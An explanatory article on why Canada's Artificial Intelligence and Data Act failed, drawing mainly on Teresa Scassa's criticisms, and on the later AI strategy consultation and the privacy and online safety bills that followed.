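# Teresa Scassa on the failure of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and what should follow it

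## What AIDA would have done, and how it died

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the Canadian federal government's first attempt at a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The government tabled it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, after a new private-sector privacy law and an act creating a tribunal for privacy cases. The bill died in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

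Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy, had criticised AIDA since 2022. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported in 2023 that she also sat on the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. Its members were volunteers, and Scassa (2023) wrote in *Regulating AI in Canada*, a Canadian Bar Review article, that the council's mandate did not include advice on regulation.

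### The duties and who would have owed them

AIDA relied on ex ante measures, which are duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as assessing and reducing a system's risks. Scassa thought this approach probably suited AI. Drawing on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, she argued that people injured by an AI system will often struggle to prove the cause, that trade secrets and technical complexity make such lawsuits enormously costly, and that some harms are hard to quantify. Assessing risks at the design stage can reveal faults before anyone has to sue over them.

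The duties would have applied to anyone who designed, developed or made available an AI system, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The bill as tabled, reproduced in AGORA's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), defined an AI system broadly as any technology that works at least partly on its own, processes data about human activities through machine learning "or another technique", and produces content, decisions, recommendations or predictions.

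Most of the duties, however, applied only to a "high-impact system". Companies had to assess whether their own systems met that definition, but the bill left the criteria to regulations that the cabinet would write later. The best available guide was a companion document that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for the bill, published nine months after tabling. In *Regulating AI in Canada*, a conference talk with the same title as the article, Scassa (2023) went through the document's factors, which included the severity of the possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and how well other laws already dealt with the risk.

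Suppose that a Toronto company sold résumé-ranking software to employers across the country and concluded that the software was high-impact. Under sections 8 to 12 of the bill, the company had to:

- set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or "biased output"
- monitor whether its staff followed those measures and whether they worked
- keep records of the measures, and of its reasons for classing the software as high-impact
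- publish a plain-language description of the software, covering its use, its outputs and the steps taken against risk
- notify the minister as soon as feasible if the software caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

A separate duty, on the handling of anonymized data, applied whether or not a system was high-impact.

The bill covered only harm to individuals, which it defined as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss. It defined biased output as output that, without justification, disadvantaged an individual on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. An applicant who lost a job because of the résumé software would fit these definitions, but the effect on a whole community whose members the software ranked low at hundreds of employers would not. Scassa objected that such collective harms matter just as much and that some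 biases become evident only in the aggregate. The federal government already had a broader model in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires federal departments to consider effects on communities and even ecosystems when they use software to help make decisions.

### Enforcement and penalties

The minister of industry would have enforced AIDA while also heading the department that supports the Canadian AI sector. The minister could demand a company's general records at any time. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules, the minister could order an audit at the company's expense and then order the company to act on the findings. The minister could also order a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could make any of these orders enforceable as a court order by filing it in the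 Federal Court. The bill also allowed for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's department who assisted the minister and, as Scassa noted, had no security of tenure.

The maximum fines were severe. A company that breached any of the duties would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, or C$5 million or 2% if prosecutors chose the simpler summary procedure. A company that could show due diligence had a defence. But only a court could impose these fines, after a criminal proceeding, as the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* explains. The bill also provided for administrative penalties, which need no prosecution, but left the amounts, the procedure and even the choice of decision-maker to regulations.

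A second group of offences covered more serious conduct. It would have been a crime to build or use an AI system with personal information while knowing or believing that the information had been obtained illegally, to release a system that caused serious harm while knowing such harm was likely or being reckless about it, or to release a system with intent to defraud the public. The maximum fine rose to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals could have faced up to five years less a day in prison.

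AIDA would have given people affected by AI systems no rights of their own and no way to lodge a complaint, so they would have had to rely on privacy law, human rights law or an ordinary lawsuit. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, it would not have banned any use of AI outright.

### The amendments of November 2023

The government tried to repair the bill while the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) was studying it. Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm bulletin, dates the full text of the AIDA amendments to 28 November 2023. In the covering letter, François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity.

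The main answer was a schedule of seven classes of use that would make a system high-impact:

1. decisions about employment, including hiring, pay and dismissal
2. decisions about whether to provide services to a person, at what cost and in what order of priority
3. the use of biometric information to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
4. the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
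5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which Health Canada already regulates
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them
7. assistance to police in their law enforcement work.

The Toronto company would no longer have had to guess, because its software clearly belonged to the first class. The cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes after considering the effects on individuals and society and whether another law already covered the use.

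Scassa later told INDU that the government introduced AIDA five months before the public launch of generative AI in November 2022 and that the bill "was not prepared" for it, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology in the 45th Parliament*. To address this, a second change added duties for general-purpose systems, meaning systems designed for many fields and uses, including uses their makers had not foreseen. Before first releasing such a system, a company had to assess and reduce its risks, test whether the safeguards worked, and obtain an outside assessment of its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company also had to make its best efforts to let the public recognise the output as AI-made. If people might mistake any AI system for a human being, its operator had to make sure the system told them it was not human.

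The minister's amendments also divided the duties by role. The tabled text had put everyone from the designer to the operator in a single category, "person responsible", and developers had complained that they might have to answer for what happened after a product left their hands. The amendments required whoever supplied a machine learning model for a high-impact system to take measures on the training data and prepare a model card, which describes the model. Whoever put the finished system on the market had to test it and write a manual. Operators had to keep humans overseeing the system. If it had caused serious harm, or its safeguards against such harm were failing, they had to report to the commissioner and shut the system down until they had fixed the problem.

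The commissioner also gained powers to conduct audits, enter business premises and test systems. The minister kept the power to order a company to fix or withdraw a system, and the commissioner stayed inside ISED.

These changes made AIDA much clearer, but regulations still had to supply the detail of most duties, and the definition of harm still covered only harm to individuals. In her INDU testimony, Scassa also questioned the schedule because its classes mainly concerned uses of AI on people, although systems in factories and other industrial settings can carry serious risks too.

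### What AIDA left out

Scassa told the committee that AIDA, though regarded as a broad, cross-sectoral statute, had important limitations. One was that it applied only to interprovincial and international trade. The constitution gives Parliament power over that trade and leaves business within a single province largely to the provinces. In the Canadian Bar Review, Scassa interpreted this limit to mean that, in practice, AIDA would cover a for-profit organisation if it had customers outside the province or country where it was headquartered. AIDA's duties would not have applied to a firm that built and sold its software only within Manitoba.

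PIPEDA, the current federal privacy law, applies even to commerce within a province unless the province has passed a substantially similar law. AIDA had no such provision, so provinces would have had to fill the gap themselves. The trade restriction appeared in the part of the bill that set out companies' duties, but the more serious offences applied to "every person", with no mention of trade.

The bill also excluded federal government institutions. A private company that sold a high-impact system to a federal department would have had duties as its supplier, but the department would have had none as its user, and the bill would not have covered systems that civil servants built themselves. In the notes to the amendments, the minister defended this exclusion by arguing that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms already binds government more tightly than business and that the Directive on Automated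 Decision-Making governs federal systems.

The exclusion went further for defence and security. AIDA did not apply to any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency. Scassa took this to exempt the companies that supply AI to these bodies as well, which is a natural reading, though the clause does not mention suppliers. The exclusion's breadth troubled her more than its principle. It covered software for recruiting or managing staff as well as software for weapons, and the Department of National Defence had made headlines in 2020 by contracting for an AI hiring tool. The draft EU law exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. The cabinet could also have extended AIDA's exclusion to other federal and provincial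 agencies by regulation. None of the November 2023 amendments changed these exclusions.

### From first reading to prorogation

According to the Parliament of Canada's official record, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), the bill had its first reading on 16 June 2022. Second reading, when members vote on a bill's general principle, ended on 24 April 2023 with votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. INDU considered the bill at 34 meetings between September 2023 and September 2024.

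The committee began clause-by-clause review in April 2024 but stalled over the privacy tribunal. Opposition members feared that the tribunal would slow enforcement and weaken the Privacy Commissioner, according to the law firm Gowling WLG (2025). Members also discussed separating AI from privacy so that the privacy reforms could go ahead, but reached no agreement.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Governor General Mary Simon agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and stops committee work. A bill belongs to the session in which it was introduced, so any bill that has not received Royal Assent, the final step in making a law, lapses when that session ends.

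A government that still wants such a bill must introduce it again and take it through three readings in each house, as Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains. The House of Commons can instead agree, unanimously or by adopting a motion, to restore a bill at the stage it had reached, but Fasken's *Prorogation’s Digital Impact* (2025) called the chance of this remote in the political climate then. That chance ended when a general election was called on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due back (Wagner, 2025).

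AIDA's failure did not change the protections or burdens Canadian companies already had. In the May 2023 talk, Scassa had estimated that the regulations would take at least two years after the bill passed. On that estimate, AIDA's duties would have started in late 2025 at the earliest, with gentle enforcement at first.

### Scassa's call to separate AI from privacy

Scassa first responded that January in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She said Bill C-27's privacy reforms were "far from perfect", but that a new government should bring them forward as quickly as possible, and that "starting from scratch or deprioritizing it would be a mistake". She supported severing AIDA from the package if it returned.

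The reason for separating the two was speed, since keeping them together would have made the privacy reforms wait for AIDA, which was far less mature. The privacy reforms had been through a good deal of consultation, revision and debate, and an earlier version, Bill C-11, had died before the 2021 election. The government had tabled AIDA without public consultation, and Scassa's 2023 article had recommended scrapping it and starting a proper consultation. There was also some outside pressure to hurry, because the European Commission had renewed its finding that Canadian law protects personal data adequately, and the IAPP reported that the expected passage of Bill C-27 had been a key factor. Easy data transfers from Europe depend on that finding.

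Scassa acknowledged in the same interview that separating AIDA from the privacy half of the bill had a drawback, because without an AI law Canada risked losing its chance to have compliance with Canadian rules accepted under the EU AI Act. Separation also might not have sped things up. The dispute that held up the committee in 2024 was about the tribunal, which belonged to the privacy half, and removing AIDA would not have settled it. Still, Gowling WLG found a widespread sense afterwards that combining the two subjects had hindered progress.

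The government eventually separated privacy reform from AI legislation. On 15 June 2026, seventeen months after prorogation and much later than Scassa had wanted, it introduced Bill C-36, whose title includes a new privacy act but no AI act. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as a replacement for PIPEDA's privacy regime.

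## Why the bill failed, and whether the government learned from it

Bill C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued, but prorogation does not explain why the bill was still in committee two and a half years after tabling, or why the government later brought back privacy reform without AIDA. Scassa made three criticisms that help explain both. She said that the government did not consult the public before tabling AIDA, left most of the substance to later regulations, and wrote the bill before generative AI reached the public. She published the first two criticisms in 2023, while the bill was before Parliament, and raised the third in her INDU testimony in early 2026. She expressly described only the lack of consultation as a reason the bill had stalled.

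### No consultation before tabling

AIDA surprised even people who followed digital policy. The prime minister's December 2021 mandate letter to the industry minister emphasised data protection and fair competition online. Scassa noted in her Canadian Bar Review article that the letter mentioned AI only in connection with standards, international coordination, innovation and research. Six months later the government tabled a bill with criminal penalties for AI companies.

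In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, Scassa said a consultation would have improved public understanding of AI and let the government explain its "very particular approach" to governing it. The government instead explained its approach in the companion document, nine months after the bill. She said the lack of consultation reduced trust in the government and led to misconceptions that "made it very difficult to move forward" with the bill. She gave the committee no examples of these misconceptions, so it is hard to judge how much damage they did.

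PIPEDA, by contrast, was built around a privacy code that the Canadian Standards Association had developed with a range of stakeholders before the government wrote the law. Critics later found PIPEDA too weak, but its basic rules were familiar to the organisations that had to follow them.

The government consulted on AIDA after tabling it. Champagne, the industry minister, told INDU in September 2023 that officials had held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 with business leaders, academics and civil society (Hemmadi, 2023, *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work—or a do-over*). Those meetings led to amendments, but they were held too late to ask whether Canada wanted this kind of law at all.

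### Substance left to regulations

The preamble of Bill C-27 called for an "agile regulatory framework". The government tried to achieve this by leaving detail to regulations, which ministers can change more easily than Parliament can change an act. Scassa called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque". Besides defining a high-impact system, the regulations would have had to specify how companies should reduce risks, which harms were serious enough to report, how to anonymize data and who could work as an auditor.

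Scassa argued that the government had misunderstood agility. Drawing on a World Economic Forum report, she described agile regulation as a process in which regulators try out rules, measure the effects and adjust, for example in a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new products under supervision. AIDA created no separate regulator who could do this. It gave the minister an advisory committee but did not fix the committee's membership or require it to report, and the minister could choose whether to publish its advice.

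Scassa also warned that key parts of such a law might never take effect. Her example was Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, which gave people a right to sue. Twelve years later that right was still not in force, because the government had not written the necessary regulations.

When Champagne promised in 2023 to list the classes of high-impact systems, Scassa told Hemmadi that this "still leaves the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation". She was largely right, because the amendments published a month later added detail but did not make the commissioner independent or widen the definition of harm. Champagne had also said Canada could be the first country with a regulatory framework for AI. Scassa answered that there was "no prize" for being first and asked for a "broad national conversation" instead.

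The missing detail led many others to resist the bill, including businesses, academics and rights groups. Startup and corporate executives told the government that the lack of detail created uncertainty and could stifle innovation, and the IAPP reported that some lawmakers shared the complaint.

Scassa acknowledged that the constitution's division of powers and Canada's habit of regulating government and business separately partly explained the bill's defects, so she did not blame the drafters for all of them.

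### The arrival of generative AI

Scassa said the bill "was not prepared" for generative AI when she was asked about regulating agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. She was using AIDA to illustrate how hard it is for lawmakers to keep up, and did not say that generative AI caused the bill to fail.

But it did make the bill harder to pass. The government had to add a set of duties for general-purpose systems 17 months after tabling the bill, when INDU had already begun its hearings. Attard-Frost (2025) reports in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* that the Canadian Union of Public Employees then asked the committee for enough time to study the changes. A consultation in early 2022 would not have prevented the late changes, because hardly anyone outside the field was discussing such systems yet.

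### Other explanations

Constantine Karbaliotis, a privacy lawyer, blamed party politics. He told the IAPP in January 2025 that delays in committee "to avoid giving the government a 'win'" had much more to do with the bill's failure than Trudeau's resignation did. The Liberals had no majority, so the opposition parties could outvote them in committee if they acted together. On this view, even a well-drafted AI bill that followed a long consultation could have failed the same way.

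Some evidence supports this. The committee had stalled over the privacy tribunal, not AIDA, and Bill C-11 had died with no AI act attached. The IAPP suggested another cause of delay, also unrelated to AIDA, which was that members of Parliament had less reason to hurry once the European Commission had renewed its approval of Canadian privacy law. But the opposition had substantive objections to the tribunal, and Karbaliotis offered no evidence that its real aim was to deny the government a success.

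Delay in committee also cannot explain what happened afterwards. The Liberals stayed in power after the 2025 election and could have tabled both halves of the bill again, but they revived only privacy reform. Scassa's criticisms help explain the difference, because AIDA had far more opponents and far less preparation behind it than privacy reform did. A change in priorities may explain it too. Barry Sookman, a lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, told the IAPP before the election that the G7 countries would concentrate on AI adoption that year.

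Blair Attard-Frost, who studies AI governance and was then at the University of Toronto, agreed with much of Scassa's diagnosis. She blamed an exclusionary process, vague requirements and weak oversight, and thought the amendments did too little and came too late. INDU heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs, and many of them called the duties on high-impact systems vague and insufficient. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the government to redesign the bill around human, labour and privacy rights. The Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations during drafting.

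The two scholars differ on who was left out. Scassa told INDU that AIDA surprised industry as well as academia and civil society, though she allowed that some discussions might have happened privately. Attard-Frost wrote that government records show the government developed AIDA mainly in private with a select group of industry representatives. If those talks began before June 2022, some companies were much less surprised than Scassa thought. In that case, explaining the bill earlier would not be enough, and the groups most exposed to harm from AI would also need as much access to the drafters as companies had.

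Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber of McGill University traced the problem to ISED, the department whose job is to make Canadian industry more productive and competitive. They argued that a department that both promotes and regulates a technology will tend to favour promotion. Hemmadi reported that in 2023 they wanted the government to drop AIDA and write a new law that dealt with monopoly power and protected workers' rights.

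Scassa had made a similar point about ISED's two roles, but Brandusescu and Sieber gave it more weight. A senior official defended the arrangement to Hemmadi, saying that the AI commissioner needed to stay close to policy work on the technology and that the commissioners of competition and patents also have ties to ISED. This defence addresses enforcement but not the concern about who writes the rules. If Brandusescu and Sieber were right, another consultation run by ISED would also lean towards industry.

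### The thirty-day sprint of October 2025

ISED's next large exercise on AI policy was a consultation on a new national AI strategy. Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, launched it on 26 September 2025 as a 30-day "national sprint", according to UBC's *Help define the next chapter of Canada's AI leadership* (2025). A task force of 26 experts would consult their own networks on assigned themes and report in November, while the public could answer an online survey or email comments from 1 to 31 October.

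CKOM reported that Solomon told a conference in Montreal that September, "We need to update and move quickly." Several task force members later made the same case in more detail, warning that countries that hesitate end up regulating what others have built. AIDA's history also lends their argument some support, since generative AI overtook the bill so soon.

Scassa welcomed the decision to consult but criticised how the government did it. As the sprint began, she complained in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy* that few task force members specialised in ethics or social science and that none were experts on labour or the environment. Only three of the 26 had the theme of safe AI and public trust: an engineering dean, the chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere, and the director of a research centre on media and democracy. The other themes included adoption, commercialization,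 investment and infrastructure. Scassa called the sprint "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion", arguing that the government already had a strategy of rapid adoption and wanted recommendations to support it.

She also objected to the instruction for members to consult their networks, which sounded to her "a lot like insider networking". People tend to know others who think as they do. Because the members were private citizens, their conversations would probably leave no records that anyone could request under the Access to Information Act. The press release gave the general public no link to the consultation and named the wrong website.

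A large group of Black academics wrote to Solomon, to the prime minister and to other party leaders to object that the task force had no Black members, even though biased AI systems pose particular risks to Black Canadians. The government then added a Black law student, and the task force eventually grew to 28 members, four of them on the safety theme. More than 150 organisations and individuals signed an open letter asking for a longer deadline, a more representative task force and a less biased survey. Civil society critics boycotted the process and set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which took submissions until March 2026.

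The task force could not keep to the schedule either, and its reports appeared only in early February 2026. Scassa pointed out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the public had received no extension. She wrote that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and people who are already busy at work or at home. In her view, the criticism of AIDA "should have been a lesson to ISED" about how much people wanted a say on AI.

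The government's case for speed does not justify the short deadline it gave the public. The government released its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, seven months after the survey closed. It could have given the public another month without delaying the strategy.

### Who replied, and how ISED sorted the replies

The response was still large. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) counted more than 11,300 respondents and called the exercise the largest public consultation in the department's history. About 83% replied as individuals. All respondents combined gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each. Many of the questions, such as how much computing capacity Canada would need and in what formats, required specialist knowledge.

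The respondents were not representative of Canadians. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 35% worked in information technology or cybersecurity. Of the 3,132 who gave a location for their organisation, fewer than 8% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. The replies therefore show what concerned the respondents, but not how common those concerns are among Canadians.

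ISED used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to clean the survey answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the work at several stages and required the system to put at least 90% of responses in the right category. With 64,600 answers, that standard would allow more than 6,000 errors. ISED also used the models' output in drafting the summary, sometimes word for word. It said the method was months faster than traditional ones.

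Scassa praised ISED for disclosing this and for publishing both the raw survey data and the task force reports. Outsiders could check the summary without waiting for a long access-to-information request, and she wanted this to become standard government practice. She wrongly described the language models as unspecified, although the summary names all four.

Attard-Frost was much less satisfied in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. ISED had not published its prompts or classification criteria, or explained in detail how staff checked the results. Respondents could not opt out of having a language model process their answers, and ISED did not say whether any data had left Canada. Attard-Frost also objected that the summary listed conflicting demands, such as stronger regulation and faster adoption, without showing how many people had made each one. Publishing the data was an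 improvement on the drafting of AIDA, but without the prompts and criteria nobody can repeat ISED's analysis and find where it went wrong.

### What the summary left out

Michael Geist, a law professor and colleague of Scassa's at the University of Ottawa, was among the first to use the published material to check ISED's work. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) put all 32 task force reports into ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. He found that ISED had softened the experts' advice. Many had said that Canada's problem was a failure to turn excellent research into products and companies, and some had blamed slow government procurement and funding decisions. ISED instead presented a list of parallel priorities with few trade-offs.

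The difference was greatest on trust and safety. The experts agreed that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, but some wanted regulation quickly, while others feared that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. According to Geist, the government had created "an illusion of consensus".

A weakness of Geist's method is that a language model asked for disagreements will probably emphasise them, but reporting on the memos themselves supports him on regulation. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI task force is split* that Daniel Debow, chair of the advocacy group Build Canada, urged the government to avoid new regulations and apply existing laws. Cohere's Joelle Pineau also preferred existing laws, with a new unit to coordinate policy across departments. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student, wanted bans on some uses, such as real-time biometric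 surveillance, and a new commission that could conduct audits. Taylor Owen of McGill proposed a digital safety regulator that could impose penalties.

ISED's summary directs readers to the dataset of the public's survey answers, although Geist also wrote that the government had not posted them. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, from the technology news site BetaKit, counted keywords in those answers and found that respondents mentioned ethical harms about as often as economic benefits. A keyword count cannot show what respondents wanted the government to do about either.

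Scassa looked for that in ISED's summary of the public's replies and found repeated calls for binding rules. Respondents wanted "meaningful regulation" alongside commercialization, and many demanded strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties for companies that broke the rules. She wrote that the summary's conclusions reduced these demands to "regulatory clarity" and streamlined regulatory frameworks. On public trust, ISED reported a general consensus in favour of openness and sound governance, backed by certification, independent audits and public education about AI. Scassa called this "a rather convenient consensus around where the government was likely heading". She regarded these tools as basically soft law and self-regulation unless a wider framework added accountability and oversight.

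She overstated the point slightly, because the conclusions also mention "strict liability laws", which would make companies pay for harm even if they had not been careless. These laws appear only among measures to protect critical assets, though, and the calls for penalties and for strict regulation of generative AI did disappear.

Scassa and Geist criticised the same document for different reasons. Geist thought ISED had hidden the experts' doubts about regulation, whereas Scassa thought the department had understated the public's demand for it. Both can be right, and in both cases someone who read only the conclusions would miss how much people disagreed about new laws.

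The government had made some progress since 2022. It asked for views before settling its strategy and published the evidence its critics used against it. But it had chosen the themes and most of the advisers before the public could comment, and its summary did not mention the controversy over the process. On 23 July 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) opened another consultation, on how people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system and where online content comes from. This time it asked about a specific problem and said the answers would help shape its next steps.

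## Federal rules without a general AI law: oversight and a plan for reform

On 9 March 2026 Scassa told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) that the government seemed to have given up on AIDA, but that Canada still had "a considerable amount of AI regulation". She cited a recent KPMG survey in which 92% of Canadians believed the country had no AI regulation. She said this was because the rules are fragmented, hard to notice and often soft law, so they may not look like regulation to ordinary people (*Evidence Number 027*, 2026).

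Scassa said she was using the word "regulation" broadly, and her federal examples range from statutes that courts enforce to non-binding advice.

### What already applies

PIPEDA governs how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information, so it applies to many commercial AI systems. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, told INDU two weeks after Scassa that the Privacy Commissioner was investigating ChatGPT for training on Canadians' personal data without consent, according to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 029* (2026). The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners jointly reported in 2026 on violations of Canadian privacy laws by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Their report is linked in the notes to PolCommTech's *Privacy and AI with Teresa Scassa* (2026), a podcast episode released on 2 December.

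PIPEDA is weak when a company refuses to cooperate. The commissioner can investigate and publicly name the company, but cannot order it to do anything or impose a serious penalty. Only the Federal Court can issue orders and award damages, as the legal blog privacylawyer.ca explains. The law also relies heavily on consent and was written before automated decision-making reached today's scale, a weakness noted in *Bill C-36* (2026), a post by CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa.

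Suppose an online retailer uses software to decide which customers may pay in instalments. A customer who is turned down can complain about how the retailer used her data, but PIPEDA does not require the retailer to test the software for bias before using it. AIDA would have made the retailer assess and reduce the risk of bias, because decisions about services were one of the seven high-impact classes.

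The Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019, but not companies. It is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, so the government can change it without a vote in Parliament. The government has also launched a trial register of AI in the public sector, which helps outsiders find out that a system exists but does not limit how a department uses it.

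Most of Scassa's other federal examples are voluntary. They include a guide to generative AI for the public service, a list of suppliers that have committed to responsible AI principles, technical standards, and private certification of companies that follow them. Regulators such as the Competition Bureau also publish guidance on AI. Amendments to the Red Tape Reduction Act, another of her examples, may loosen binding rules. They will allow regulatory sandboxes across the federal sector, and regulators often relax some requirements during a sandbox test.

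Outside specially regulated fields such as medical devices, little in federal law requires a company to check an AI system before using it on people.

### Who checks, and with what powers

Scassa said guidance was important in the early days of a technology, but that public confidence would later require oversight and some contexts might need compulsory rules. If the government left oversight to existing regulators, she said, it would have to consider what legislative changes they needed and whether they had the resources for "complex expanding mandates". She did not name the contexts or the regulators. The Privacy Commissioner is an obvious candidate, with a growing number of AI cases and few powers to settle them.

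She testified three months before the government released AI for All and introduced Bills C-34 and C-36, so she was not assessing any of them. In the December podcast, she still argued that policymakers lacked urgency about updating privacy law for AI.

In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), also known as AI for All, ministers promised "a safety-first approach grounded in law" but not an AI law. Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) describes a targeted policy framework in place of a single statute. BLG (2026), another law firm, expects more intervention through privacy law, online safety law, and measures against deepfakes and surveillance pricing (using personal data to set prices for individual customers).

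The strategy's own safety measures are mostly non-binding. The government will spend C$50 million on expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track new risks and evaluate AI models, but it announced no power to make companies submit models for evaluation. It will also create a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. The program's description does not require companies to take part, so a careless company could opt out.

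The two bills would create legal duties. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would impose safety obligations on social media platforms, chatbot services and other online services, and establish a Digital Safety Commission, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. That would put chatbot companies under a regulator, but it would not help the retailer's customer, whose problem does not involve a chatbot.

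Geist had warned INDU in March against adding chatbots to online harms legislation. The government's earlier online harms bill exempted private messages and did not require companies to monitor users proactively. He argued that extending it to chatbots would require "gutting the very privacy protections" that the government had added after criticism of its first proposals.

Bill C-36 would do more for the customer. Parliament Audit, an independent civic project, reports in *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) that the bill includes rights against automated decision-making and fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue. AIDA would have set the same maximum fines for its most serious offences. But the rights in Bill C-36 would help only people who know that software made the decision and have time to challenge it, while AIDA's duties would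 have applied before the retailer turned anyone down. Bill C-36 is also a privacy law, so it would have little effect on the industrial systems that Scassa thought AIDA's schedule neglected.

The new law would still rely on consent, as Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) points out. Scassa and the podcast's host, Elizabeth Dubois, discussed why consent-based protections are struggling to keep up with AI systems that need huge amounts of data.

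Bill C-36 would also change who enforces privacy law. Bennett had asked for a Privacy Commissioner with the tools and budget to take on the largest AI companies. The government instead proposed moving enforcement to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which it had first proposed in Bill C-34 less than a week earlier, as Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* explains. A single body could help, since a complaint about a chatbot may raise both safety and privacy questions. Geist (2026) nevertheless called the move the bill's biggest mistake. He welcomed the new rights and penalties but expected the commission to be overloaded and to take years to set up. In a second post, Geist (2026) estimated that Canadians would see no substantive privacy reform until 2030 or later.

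Some of that delay comes from a practice Scassa had criticised in AIDA, that of leaving key decisions to regulations. In *Years of Uncertainty*, an October piece mainly about a surveillance bill, Geist (2026) observed that this had become the government's usual approach to digital bills, including those on privacy and social media, and that the regulations take years to complete.

Parliament also made slow progress on the bills. In late August, the Parliament of Canada's page for *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* still listed Bill C-36 at second reading. On 26 October, Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, described a Parliament "back in full swing" and debating social media rules and privacy reform. In early November, he wrote that a separate Senate bill on age verification was complicating Bill C-34, which was still a plan. The oversight gap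 Scassa described in March remains open until the bills pass and take effect.

### A map of the laws that will change

Scassa also told INDU that a piecemeal approach to AI leads to piecemeal law reform. She wanted the government to set out which reforms were necessary and which it was already considering, and called this "a clear AI governance strategy". The 2025 consultation on the AI strategy had not set these out.

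Critics can read a single bill and see what is missing, as Scassa did with AIDA's narrow definition of harm. When the government spreads reform over several bills and reviews, a problem can more easily go unaddressed.

AI for All, the government's AI strategy, sets out part of a plan for reform. It lists a new consumer privacy law, online safety laws, protection of elections against AI-enabled misinformation, and the continuing review of the Privacy Act, which covers the government's own use of personal information. CPA Ontario's *Canada's National AI Strategy* gives winter 2026–27 as the expected date for the results of that review. Ministers began acting on the list within two weeks of releasing the strategy, when they introduced bills on consumer privacy and online safety.

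But the strategy has a large gap, because it does not say which law will deal with biased AI systems such as hiring software. It acknowledges that AI systems will make important decisions about people in hiring, lending, health care and public services, and the government promises to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias. Yet none of the key actions in the chapter on protecting Canadians mentions bias, and the chapter names no anti-discrimination law that the government intends to change.

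A map would also show which reforms depend on others. Because Bill C-36 relies on a commission that began in Bill C-34, trouble with one bill could delay the other.

The government's transparency consultation, which ran from July to September, illustrates what happens without a plan. The government asked how people can recognise AI systems and AI-made content, treating this as an open question nearly three years after the November 2023 amendments to AIDA had proposed legal duties on both.

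Ministers could revise Scassa's map whenever their plans changed, and Parliament could follow the changes. The map would therefore not hold the government to a fixed timetable, which it might oppose on the grounds that AI changes too quickly. AI for All also stresses the need to adapt. When an MP asked whether AI was important enough for a special committee to keep the discussion going, Scassa said it would be "very helpful".

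### Selling AI in Europe

Scassa also worried that inaction could hurt Canada's trade. In January 2025, she warned the IAPP that Canada could lose European recognition of its AI rules. With that recognition, a Canadian company could have done most of the compliance work once and sold its system in both markets. If the United States also changed course on AI regulation under President Trump, Canada would be in a difficult position between its two trading partners.

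Losing this arrangement would make exports more expensive but would not stop them. A Canadian company could still comply with the EU law directly. The federal Trade Commissioner Service explains in its *European Union AI Act* guide that exporters begin by working out their role under the law and their system's level of risk.

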